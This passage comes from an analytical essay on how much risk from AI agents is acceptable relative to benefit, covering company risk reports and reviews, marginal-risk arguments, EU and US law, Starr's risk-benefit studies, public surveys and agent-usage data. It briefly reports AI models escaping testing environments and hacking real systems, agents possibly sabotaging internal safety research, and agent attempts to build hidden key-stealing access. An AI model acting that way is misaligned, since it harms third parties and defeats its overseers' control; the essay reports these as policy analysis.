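Outside reviewers provide a partial check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers saw only the company's internal version of the report. METR had much wider access for a later assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's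 early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's February assessment of the risks from automated R&D had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. These reviewers examined risk, so an independent check on the balance between risks and benefits would also need someone to examine the benefits.

Two decisions in 2026 show how much discretion the policy leaves. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release its strongest model but was using it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Withholding a model from customers protects the public from misuse but doesn't address sabotage inside the company, which still benefits from faster research.

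In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough, and limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could continue past January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This is good evidence that a company can weigh benefits and still accept a costly delay. But Anthropic chose the delay, and nobody outside the company could have required it.

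### When a rival would cause the harm anyway

Anthropic said it abandoned the old promise because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote in July that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

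This is an argument for judging a company by its marginal risk. Let R be the harm a company's agent causes, and let s be the harm that rivals' agents would cause in its place if the company withdrew, as a fraction of R. Then

marginal risk = (1 − s)R

The table applies this to three invented cases.

| Use of the agent | Harm a year (R) | Harm rivals would cause instead | s | Marginal risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
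| Criminals use it for cyberattacks | 25 attacks | 20 attacks | 0.8 | 5 attacks |
| Customers use it to manage records | 10 serious accidents | 15 serious accidents | 1.5 | −5 accidents |
| The company uses it for its own safety research | 1 act of sabotage | none | 0 | 1 act |

The argument is strongest for the record-keeping agent. If the company withdraws, its customers switch to a less reliable product and five more accidents happen each year. A pause by one company makes the world less safe when s is greater than 1, which requires its rivals to be more dangerous than it is. Any leading company would find this hard to show about its competitors. Johnson reports that during the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped from testing environments, and that some hacked into real systems while pursuing a goal.

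The main objection to judging companies by marginal risk is that it can leave most of the harm unaccounted for. Suppose four companies sell similar agents, and criminals use each for 25 cyberattacks a year, or 100 in total. If any one company withdraws, 20 of its 25 attacks happen anyway through a rival's agent, so each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of 5 attacks. These figures add up to 20, and no company is held responsible for the other 80. If the limit were a marginal risk of 10 attacks per company, all four would pass, even though they could prevent all 100 attacks by withdrawing together. Raman and colleagues raise a similar objection to using existing models as the only baseline.

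Anthropic has tried to limit this use of the argument. Its Risk Reports also assess "absolute" risk, defined as the risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In the example, this risk is 100 attacks. If the absolute risk is high and Anthropic wants to proceed partly because its own contribution is small, it must describe how its safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. These steps make it harder to use the argument quietly. But a high absolute risk doesn't stop a release, and every rival's board could approve its own release on the same grounds, citing the risk from Anthropic.

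The argument barely applies to sabotage inside a company. If Anthropic switched off an agent that might tamper with its safety research, no competitor's agent would take its place on Anthropic's computers. Anthropic could reply that it would then fall behind less careful companies and lose influence over the industry. That might be true, but it is a lost benefit that belongs in B, and subtracting it from R as well would count it twice.

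A law binding every developer would solve much of the problem, because no company could gain by ignoring it. According to Johnson, Amodei favours pausing the training and release of new models until suitable safeguards exist. Johnson also reports that Amodei suggested Congress let a federal centre decide when a pause is needed. Amodei also indicated that Anthropic would not stand aside while competitors overtook it.

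### Policies at other companies

The table compares Anthropic's policy with frameworks that three competitors published in 2025.

| Policy | Does it weigh benefits? | Who decides? | Can a competitor's release relax a safeguard? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes, in every Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust too if marginal risk is central | Yes, with disclosure |
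| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not in the release test, which asks whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Yes, on stated conditions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | As a general aim, in balancing protection against access and innovation | A company governance body that reviews a safety case | Possibly, since some protections may depend on what other developers do |
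| Meta, February 2025 | Yes, alongside risks | Company leadership | Indirectly, through the way it defines its thresholds |

OpenAI sets the most specific conditions for lowering safeguards. It may do so if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change, and its safeguards must stay stricter than the competitor's. This prevents companies from competing until no safeguards are left, but two companies could still take turns loosening theirs, each staying slightly stricter than the other's last position.

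Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, which it no longer does once a competitor's model makes the same attack possible. Microsoft's February 2025 framework similarly considers how much a model adds to the tools already available, including models that anyone can download. This baseline rises as developers release more capable models, so both companies can accept more risk without separately deciding to do so.

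These policies focus on dangerous knowledge and skills, so they don't apply neatly to agents. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It lists the ability to work autonomously for long periods only as a subject for research, so that ability can't block a release by itself. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate and survive on their own. In 2024 the company made this ability a checkpoint for further testing instead, because it had decided that the ability levels it first chose didn't need those safeguards.

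*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) graded 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a quantitative risk tolerance (L in this report). xAI did set a number for release. Its 2025 framework allowed a model to be released only if it lied in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty. This limit is fixed and very lenient, and a numerical limit is useful only if it is based on some view of how much harm is tolerable.

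### European law

The EU's AI Act bans some uses outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and a company can't avoid these bans by showing that its product is useful. The Act sets a vaguer test for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and dispatching ambulances. Providers will have to reduce risk as far as technically feasible, then judge the remaining risk "acceptable", both for each hazard and overall.

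The AI Act doesn't define "acceptable" or say whether benefits count. EU law on medical devices explicitly judges whether a risk is acceptable by weighing it against the benefits to the patient, but lawmakers did not copy that wording into the AI Act. A court might infer that benefits are irrelevant, or that the provider may choose how to judge acceptability. For most high-risk uses, the provider also carries out the assessment itself.

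Benefits clearly count in emergencies. In exceptional cases, a national authority can let a high-risk system onto the market for a limited time before it has completed the usual assessment, in order to protect life and health, the environment, public security or essential infrastructure. The ambulance dispatch agent in the earlier example might qualify, but an agent that only saved its owner money would not.

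Companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models, on which most agents run, have separate duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to comply. A company that signs must define risk levels in advance, based on measurable capabilities, and may add estimates of the risk itself. It must allow a safety margin, and may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

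The Code's test for going ahead is based only on risk, but a company can still consider benefits when it sets the risk levels. Koessler and colleagues also recommend separating the decision about where to set a limit from the decision about whether a system meets it. However, they want a regulator to set the limit, while the Code lets each company set its own.

Anthropic has signed the Code, so in Europe its models are subject to the Code's limit on risk as well as the weighing of risks and benefits in its own policy. Anthropic says it will use separate documents to address legal requirements that exceed or differ from that policy. Meta declined to sign the Code but must still meet the duties in the Act itself.

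### American law

New York came close to setting a general legal limit on risk. The version of the RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from causes that included an AI system acting with no meaningful human intervention.

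The New York bill didn't specify whether benefits count in deciding if a risk is "unreasonable", although they usually do. In American negligence law, a risk is unreasonable if it outweighs the usefulness of the conduct that creates it. Under that test, a court could have allowed a very useful agent more risk than a trivial one, much as a benefit-scaled rule would. But since 2016, the federal law on toxic chemicals has required regulators to decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering costs or other factors unrelated to risk. They consider costs and benefits only afterwards, when choosing restrictions.

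The question never reached a court. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that removed the prohibition. The amended act requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It closely follows a California law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It sets no limit on that risk and doesn't specify whether benefits may justify it, so each company decides this in its own policy. A company that commits to a fixed limit must keep to it, but it can switch to weighing risks against benefits if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic rewrote its policy less than two months after the law took effect.

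## Whether people's choices show that they accept more risk for more benefit

AI companies and lawmakers have not specified how much extra risk a given benefit justifies. One place to look for an answer is people's existing choices. People drive, ski and take dangerous jobs. If they reliably accept bigger risks for bigger rewards, then allowing AI agents to pose more risk when they deliver more benefit would only extend a principle the public already follows. The shipping formula, which takes q from aviation's death rate, relies on a version of this reasoning. The best-known attempt to find a general rule is a 1969 study in *Science* by Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles.

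### Starr's cubic rule

Starr tried to infer revealed preferences from accident records. He believed that society had reached acceptable balances between the benefits and costs of technology by trial, error and correction, so an analyst could find those balances in the statistics. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes the two assumptions his method required. Records of past deaths had to show consistent patterns, and the preferences behind those patterns had to last long enough to be useful for prediction.

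Starr measured risk as the chance of death per hour of exposure, and benefit in dollars per person per year. The benefit of an activity that people choose, such as hunting, skiing, smoking or flying a private plane, was the amount an average participant spent on it. The benefit of an activity that people can hardly avoid was its estimated contribution to an average person's income. Starr classed motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards as involuntary in this sense. Starr also compared accident rates in mining with miners' wages.

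In both sets of data, the risk people accepted seemed to rise roughly with the cube of the benefit. People also seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Starr suggested that people judged other risks against the death rate from disease, which was about one death per million hours of life.

The cubic rule is R = aB³, where R is the accepted risk, B is the benefit, and a is about 1,000 times larger for voluntary activities than for involuntary ones. If the benefit doubles, the accepted risk rises eightfold. For example, if people accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death from an agent worth $1,000 a year to them, they would accept 8 in a million from a version worth $2,000 and 1 in 1,000 from one worth $10,000. A risk of 1 in 1,000 is the British ceiling for workers.

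A cubic rule is much more permissive than the benefit-scaled rule R ≤ qB. The welfare argument for the benefit-scaled rule doesn't support a cubic one, because if every death counts the same, twice the benefit can make up for at most twice as many deaths. A cubic rule would also reward companies for bundling. If a company combined two $1,000 agents into one $2,000 agent, the rule would permit eight times the risk it permitted for each original agent, or four times the total for both.

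### Fitting the curves again

Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data and found that the cubic relationship between risk and benefit largely disappeared. For mining, Starr had counted a miner's whole wage as payment for danger, although someone in a perfectly safe job also gets paid. Otway and Cohen estimated that coal miners earned about $2 an hour in 1967 for the work itself, apart from the danger, and subtracted this from their wages. The relationship between risk and the remaining pay was essentially a straight line.

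Risk that is proportional to danger money can appear to rise with the cube of the total wage. Suppose a miner earns $3 an hour, including $1 of danger money. If danger money rises by 30 cents and the rest of the wage stays the same, the total wage rises by 10% but danger money rises by 30%. Risk then also rises by 30%, close to the 33% that a cubic rule would predict from the total wage.

The correction is rough. Otway and Cohen cite manuals on wage-setting in which hazard accounts for at most 10% of pay, but subtracting $2 leaves more than 10% for anyone who earned over about $2.22 an hour. Some of the remainder was probably payment for skill. Larger coal mines also tended to pay more than smaller ones despite having fewer accidents, the opposite of what Starr's rule predicts. When Connoly and Mazur added other kinds of mining and data from different states in 1971, they concluded that the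 figures didn't justify inferring any relationship.

Otway and Cohen then fitted curves to the wider activities. Risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The choice of exponent makes an enormous difference to what a regulator would permit:

| Relationship | Exponent | Risk if benefit doubles | Risk if benefit rises tenfold |
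| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit-scaled rule, or mining wages after correction | 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| Voluntary activities, refitted | 1.8 | 3.5 times | 63 times |
| Starr's estimate | 3 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| Involuntary activities, refitted | about 6 | 64 times | 1 million times |

The sixth-power relationship that Otway and Cohen found for involuntary risks doesn't establish how people trade risk for benefit, because they fitted the curve to only three points. They left out natural hazards, which Starr had placed arbitrarily on the graph without assigning them a benefit. They fitted the curves to test Starr's claim that accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit, and said the data were too sparse to justify fitting curves for any other purpose.

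The thousandfold gap between voluntary and involuntary risk is no more reliable. With exponents of 1.8 and 6, the two curves cross, so the gap depends on the size of the benefit. A factor of 1,000 at one level of benefit would fall to about 54 if the benefit doubled and about 3 if it quadrupled. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk mattered to people, but they doubted that Starr's data could be used to measure how much.

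Starr's result depended heavily on his estimate of the benefit of electric power. He reasoned that without electricity the American economy would shrink by almost a quarter, so he valued it at about $1,000 a year per person. Otway and Cohen pointed out that the entire output of the electricity, gas and sanitation industries was only about $100 per person. If a cubic line has to pass through the electricity point, moving that point from $1,000 to $100 raises the line a thousandfold, enough to close the whole gap between involuntary and voluntary risk. Anyone estimating the benefits of agents would also have to choose between measuring what customers pay and measuring what the economy would lose without agents.

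### Putting up with a risk and approving of it

Even perfect data would show only which risks people had lived with. A person may live with a risk without accepting it, because they don't know how large it is, because avoiding it costs too much, or because nobody asked them. Starr classed smoking as a voluntary activity. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports that the share of Americans who smoked fell from 34% in 1978 to 19% in 2011. If the 1978 figure reflected a preference, many people dropped it as they learned more and as the rules and prices changed.

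Road deaths raise a similar problem. In 1966, three years before Starr's study, Congress passed a major vehicle safety law because many Americans thought cars were too dangerous. The death rate per mile has since fallen by about three-quarters. Starr could reply that this is the process of trial, error and correction at work. But then the correction was still under way in the 1960s, and a regulator who set acceptable risk from that decade's accident records would have kept it at a level that the public was trying to reduce.

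Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist at Stanford, attacked the study in a newspaper column in January 1970. Starr had counted four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional-fuel power station and compared this with the risk from nuclear power. As Lederberg described the calculation, a nuclear catastrophe would cause 10 fatal cancers per million people, so a station could have a catastrophe every two and a half years and still match the death rate of conventional power. The owner's need to protect an investment meant to last at least 30 years would then limit accidents more tightly than public safety would.

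Lederberg objected that nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500. If it caused five, an accident every 15 months would match conventional power, but if it caused 500, accidents would have to be 125 years apart. The calculation also left out injuries to unborn children and genetic mutations. Householders could make ordinary electricity safer by paying for better wiring, but Lederberg could not buy protection from a nuclear accident and was "not sure where I could emigrate". Lederberg proposed that the sponsors of an untried technology, and those who profit from it, should bear its risk.

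Starr replied that the paper described the balance society had struck in the past, without recommending it as a standard. The nuclear example was meant to show that protecting an expensive plant can require more safety than the public demands. Starr also thought the point about wiring was irrelevant, because people use electricity at home in the same way whether it comes from coal or uranium. That is correct for comparing power stations, but it doesn't answer Lederberg's complaint that people near a reactor cannot choose how much of its risk to take.

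In an earlier letter to Lederberg, Starr called the paper a "tentative attempt" to express socially accepted risk in terms of past deaths. Otway and Cohen blamed later writers for leaving out Starr's caveats and treating the results almost as laws of behaviour.

Lederberg's undated memo, *Note on Starr's analysis*, makes a more basic objection. It argues that the value a person gets from an activity should equal the money they spend on it plus the burden they see in its risk. Starr measured the benefit of voluntary activities by spending, so the claim that risk rises with benefit amounted to saying that this perceived burden rises with spending. Lederberg saw "no evident logical basis" for this as a general rule. For example, a season at the opera may cost as much as a season of skiing but carries no avalanche risk.

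Lederberg conceded that where risk varies widely without affecting what people pay, Starr was probably right that the risk doesn't greatly outweigh the money cost. But in the memo he also asked how to define an activity, for instance whether to put all knives together or sort them by length and sharpness. The same difficulty applies to agents, because an average across all of them would combine agents that send meeting reminders with agents that control a hospital's drug pumps. People's willingness to use the first kind is little evidence of whether they would accept the risks of the second.

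### Asking people what they would accept

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues measured expressed preferences by asking people directly about 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, surgery, vaccinations, handguns, bicycles, skiing, pesticides and food colouring. The 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses, whom the researchers described as generally liberal and environmentally minded.

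Some participants rated each item's total benefit to society, and others rated its total risk of death. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so 20 meant twice the benefit or risk. Everyone then judged whether each item's current risk was acceptable, and if not, how many times safer it should be or how many times riskier it could be. Adjusting the perceived risk by that factor gave the acceptable risk. For example, if driving scored 50 for risk and people wanted it five times safer, its acceptable risk was 10.

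The perceived benefits of items had little systematic relationship to their current risks. People said an item should be safer in half of all judgements, that its risk was about right in 40%, and that it could be riskier in 10%. These results are hard to reconcile with Starr's belief that society had already found acceptable balances between risk and benefit.

Acceptable risk rose with benefit, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was 0.42 among people who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits, so benefit accounted for roughly 18% and 10% of the variation in acceptable risk. With only 30 items, the lower correlation is hard to distinguish from chance. Participants also wanted the largest proportional reductions for the items they considered riskiest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75. People who wanted the same risk limit for every activity would show this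 pattern too, because the riskiest activities would have to improve most to meet it.

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in 2013 with 75 Americans from more varied backgrounds. People ranked the items much as the Oregon group had, with correlations between the two studies of 0.91 for benefit and 0.83 for risk. But the repeat no longer found a link between benefit and acceptable risk, with correlations of −0.12 and −0.19, neither distinguishable from zero. People now judged that an item should be safer only 26% of the time, perhaps because many of the activities had become less dangerous.

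Some individual results are odd. People who had rated risks gave handguns the highest acceptable risk, though handguns ranked low for benefit, while vaccinations had one of the highest benefits and a low acceptable risk. The same group wanted skiing to be 12 times safer, but on average wanted almost no change in the risk from handguns. That average could combine people who want much stricter gun laws with people who want looser ones. The replication had so few participants that it is weak evidence that benefits don't matter, but it shows that the 1978 correlation is too fragile to set a value for q.

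The wording of the question also matters. Researchers in both studies told participants that a risk was acceptable if making the activity safer would not be worth the cost, which is the question ALARP addresses. Someone could think that handguns should not be sold at all and still doubt that restricting them further would be worth it.

Participants also rated each risk on nine characteristics, including whether people take it voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is and whether it kills many people at once. In 1978, two dimensions accounted for most of the differences in these ratings: dread, which was strongest for risks that seemed catastrophic and fatal, and how new and poorly understood a risk seemed. These dimensions helped predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit.

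In the replication, people strongly associated involuntary risks with a lack of control (a correlation of 0.80). Differences in control may therefore explain much of the gap Starr found between voluntary and involuntary risks. An AI agent that handles a stranger's bank records is new, hard for that stranger to control, and capable of harming many people at once. On this evidence, people would probably accept less risk from it than from a familiar technology with the same benefit.

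### Why useful things can seem safer

People who see a technology as beneficial tend to judge it less risky. Ali Alhakami and Slovic described this inverse relationship in 1994. In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues proposed that people derive both judgements from a general feeling of liking or disliking the technology. To test this, they gave people information about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. When told only that a technology's benefits were high, people tended to lower their estimate of its risk. The inverse relationship also became stronger when people had to answer quickly.

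The 1978 study and its replication didn't find an inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit, possibly because different people rated the two. The relationship is easiest to see when the same person judges both.

Enthusiasm for an agent is a poor guide to how much risk people accept, because it can lead them to underestimate the risk. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of wiping a small firm's accounts. An owner who dislikes the agent estimates the chance at 1 in 500 and refuses to use it. Another owner, delighted by the hours it saves, estimates the chance at 1 in 10,000 and uses it. The second owner seems to have accepted a 1 in 1,000 risk in return for a large benefit, but knowingly accepted only a tenth of that risk and might have refused if told the true figure.

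A regulator who asks people to weigh benefits should therefore give them the risk estimate separately, and preferably first. The same caution applies to experts at a company that is excited about its product. If one team estimated an agent's risk and another its benefits, as separate groups of participants did in the 1978 study, liking the agent would be less likely to lower the risk estimate.

### Self-driving cars and opinion about AI

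Surveys about self-driving cars are closer to the case of AI agents, because people compare a machine with a human doing the same job. In a 2019 study, Peng Liu and colleagues asked about 500 people in China to judge levels of traffic risk from either human-driven or self-driving cars. Respondents wanted self-driving cars to be about four to five times as safe as human-driven cars before accepting them equally.

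Both kinds of car take people to the same places, so the benefit of the trip can't explain that difference. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found two other causes in studies with more than 4,500 participants, published in 2021. Many people distrust a machine's decisions even when it performs better than a human, and most think they drive better than average. A person who believes they are much safer than other drivers has little reason to switch to a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver.

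A regulator should treat the two causes differently. Drivers who overrate their own driving are making a factual mistake, and RAND's scenarios for the early introduction of self-driving cars suggest that basing policy on that mistake would lead to more deaths. Reluctance to hand over control may be reasonable, because a careful driver can lower their own risk, while a passenger in a self-driving car has to accept whatever risk the software imposes. People affected by someone else's agent have even less control than that passenger.

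Surveys about AI in general show that people can use a technology without approving of it. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. An analyst who used Starr's method would look only at how many people use AI and miss the lower level of trust.

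In an autumn 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so it has a stake in the result, and answers about superhuman AI may not carry over to an agent that books flights. Polls like this measure trust and support for restrictions, not how much more risk people would accept if the benefit doubled.

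### What users do with agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of how people used the company's models, is the closest thing to Starr's accident records for agents. Some of the data came from Claude Code, a coding agent that asks users to approve each action unless they turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned it off in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to more than 40% by around 750 sessions.

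Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, since someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt. But a higher rate of interruptions doesn't show that people catch the mistakes that matter, and an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file.

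People may grant an agent more autonomy as they use it because they have seen what it can do for them and accept more risk in return. They may also have learned that it makes fewer mistakes than they feared, in which case they are accepting no more risk than before. Some were probably changing a default setting they disliked. People who trusted the agent from the beginning may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions, so the rise in autonomy could partly reflect who kept using it. Separating these explanations would require asking the same users, over time, how risky and how useful they thought the agent was.

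People may intervene less in an agent's work partly because the agent performs better. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. An agent that fails less often needs less correction, so fewer interventions don't by themselves show that people are willing to accept more risk.

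Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, using Claude to score each action's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while routine checks that computer systems were working scored 1.1 and 8.0. These examples fit the idea that people keep closer control where mistakes are worse. Others don't fit it, such as attempts to build hidden ways of stealing access keys, which scored high on both risk and autonomy, although Anthropic suspects that many of these were tests.

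People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get longer. If so, people grant some autonomy because supervision is tedious, and a company could make them appear to prefer more autonomy by making its approval screens more annoying, without making the agent any more useful.

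Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though that would still be 8,000 in every million. Almost half of all the actions came from software engineering, where programmers can usually undo a bad change. The risk people accept there is therefore a poor guide to the risk they would accept from an agent that moves money or gives medical advice.

Use of coding agents has meanwhile grown quickly. According to a later analysis by Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025, and Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Starr might have treated this growth as evidence that people accept the risk. Otway and Cohen responded to similar evidence about cars by pointing out that car travel grew about sevenfold as it became safer, but Americans' disposable income also grew about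 fourfold, so more people could afford to drive. People may similarly use agents because their employer requires it or because colleagues who use them finish sooner.

### People outside the transaction

All of these users were making decisions about agents that worked for them. Suppose an accountant lets an agent file tax returns without checking each one. The accountant saves time, but if the agent sends hundreds of clients' records to the wrong address, most of the harm falls on the clients.

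Let b be the user's benefit, h the total expected harm and s the share of that harm that falls on the user. A well-informed user who cares only about their own interests will let the agent run when b > sh. Someone who observes this choice can therefore conclude only that

h < b / s

If the agent is worth $5,000 a year to the accountant, who would bear 2% of the harm, the choice to use it is consistent with total expected harm of up to $250,000 a year. The choice is good evidence that the benefits exceed the harm when the user bears nearly all of the harm, as a programmer working on a personal project does, but almost no evidence when the user's share is close to zero. Most users care about their clients to some extent, which lowers the maximum harm consistent with their choice, but an observer can't tell by how much.

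Making users pay for the harm they cause would raise s and make their choices more informative. Lederberg and Starr argued over a similar point about the Price–Anderson Act, an American law that limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. Lederberg (1970) wrote to Starr that if the act were only a psychological spur to investment, utilities and insurers must have been unable to analyse the economics of nuclear power objectively, including liability to third parties. If companies will build a plant only when the law limits what they owe the neighbours, their willingness to build it doesn't show that the risk to the neighbours is worth taking. The same would be true of a company that used an agent only because its contracts shifted the losses to customers.

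Fischhoff, who led the 1978 survey, later proposed a standard that doesn't infer one person's acceptance of a risk from another's. *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, 1994) calls a technology's risk socially acceptable if the benefits outweigh the risks for every member of society. The standard takes benefits into account, and Fischhoff thought it unreasonable to hold all technologies to one level of risk regardless of their benefits. People routinely take a larger risk for a larger reward, such as when they overtake a slow car. But under this standard, the person who bears the risk must also receive the reward. Fischhoff contrasts a worker who chooses to live by a factory for cheap housing and a short commute with a child whose parents couldn't afford to move when the factory arrived. Both may breathe the same air, but the child didn't choose to live there, so only the worker's decision is evidence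 of what trade is acceptable.

Because nobody could interview everyone a technology affects, Fischhoff proposed asking a sample of people, in enough depth that they understood the risks, the benefits and their own views. In the accountant's case, researchers could ask clients how large a cut in fees, if any, would make up for a stated chance that the agent exposes their records. Unlike the accountant's decision to stop checking the returns, the clients' answers would concern a risk they bear themselves. Whether the clients must also consent is a moral question that no survey can settle.

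## Who bears the harm from agents and who receives the benefit

Under Fischhoff's standard, a technology has to leave every member of society better off. Benefit-scaled and capped rules are easier to satisfy because they use one figure, B, for all the benefits, whoever receives them. An agent can satisfy these rules even if the people it endangers gain nothing from it.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2004) describes a polluting factory whose economic value to Sweden outweighs the total health risk. The neighbours bear all of that risk but receive only a small share of the money. In another example, gas is leaking inside a chemical plant. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Releasing the gas causes ten expected deaths and sending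 the repairman causes 0.9, so a manager who counted only totals would send him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse in order to avoid treating one person unfairly. This case is hard because refusing leads to about nine more expected deaths. Most cases involving agents are easier, because the rest of society usually gains only money or time.

Suppose a travel company's agent collects prices from the booking systems of 200 small hotels, and the company gains $10 million a year. The agent sometimes overloads or corrupts those systems, which costs the hotels an average of $20,000 each a year, or $4 million in total. (The figures are invented.) The company's gain exceeds the hotels' combined losses by $6 million a year, but every hotel owner loses money.

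### The compensation test

Economists' standard defence of such totals is a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change is an improvement if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, recounts Kaldor's example of Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept grain expensive. Repeal hurt landowners and helped everyone who bought bread. Kaldor thought that whether to actually compensate the landowners was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

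Let g be each person's net gain in money, with losses counted as negative. A change passes the test if

Σg > 0

To leave nobody worse off, the winners must also make payments. If t is what each person receives, or pays when it is negative, the payments must sum to zero and satisfy

g + t ≥ 0 for every person

Any change that passes the test allows for payments that meet this condition, as long as they cost little to arrange. The travel company could pay the hotels $4 million and keep $6 million, but the test doesn't require it to pay anything.

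This makes the test an awkward basis for imposing risk. If the company compensates the hotels, the test is unnecessary because they have clearly lost nothing. If it doesn't, hotel owners have no reason to care that it could have paid. How the company pays also matters. An average loss of $20,000 a year might mean that one hotel in 200 loses $4 million and the rest lose nothing. Paying every hotel $20,000 in advance would then help the hotel that suffers the loss only if it could use the money to buy insurance.

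Leaving fairness to the tax system works best when the losses are financial and fall within one country. An agent run by a company in California can easily damage a hotel's computers in Portugal, and no government taxes the company to repay the hotel. This weakens the common argument that safety regulators should choose whatever brings the largest total net benefit and let taxes handle fairness. *Accounting for the distribution of benefits & costs in benefit-cost analysis* (Hammitt, 2020) describes a continuing dispute over whether net benefits alone should decide or distribution should count as well.

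The test can also approve both a change and its reversal, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. This can happen when the change makes some goods more plentiful and others scarcer. He proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. The problem matters little for one company's agent, but it could matter for an agent policy that shifted wages and prices across an economy.

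Money is also an uneven measure of harm. Hansson observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk that values based on willingness to pay give richer people more influence. If a rich person would want $4,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death and a poor person would take $400, the implied values of their lives are $40 million and $4 million. An analyst who used those figures could move a danger from a rich district to a poor one and record a gain. Adjusting for income, or using one value for everyone, removes that distortion but doesn't compensate the people made worse off.

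### Hansson's criteria for imposing a risk

Hansson accepts that people have a right not to be put at risk and asks when exceptions are justified. He considers five possible rules, each of which fixes a fault in the one before.

| Someone may be exposed to a risk only if... | Example it allows | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a greater benefit to anyone outweighs it | the polluting factory | one person's danger can pay for another's gain |
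| a greater benefit to that person outweighs it | a risky operation on a consenting patient | it would stop almost all traffic, because drivers endanger strangers |
| the rule above is met, or several people run the same risk under an arrangement that benefits that person | driving | people can't exchange one kind of risk for another |
| it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage | living near a factory whose products only others use, while using products from a factory elsewhere | one class could bear most of the danger and gain very little |
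| it belongs to an equitable system of that kind | the same exchange, on fair terms | "equitable" needs a definition |

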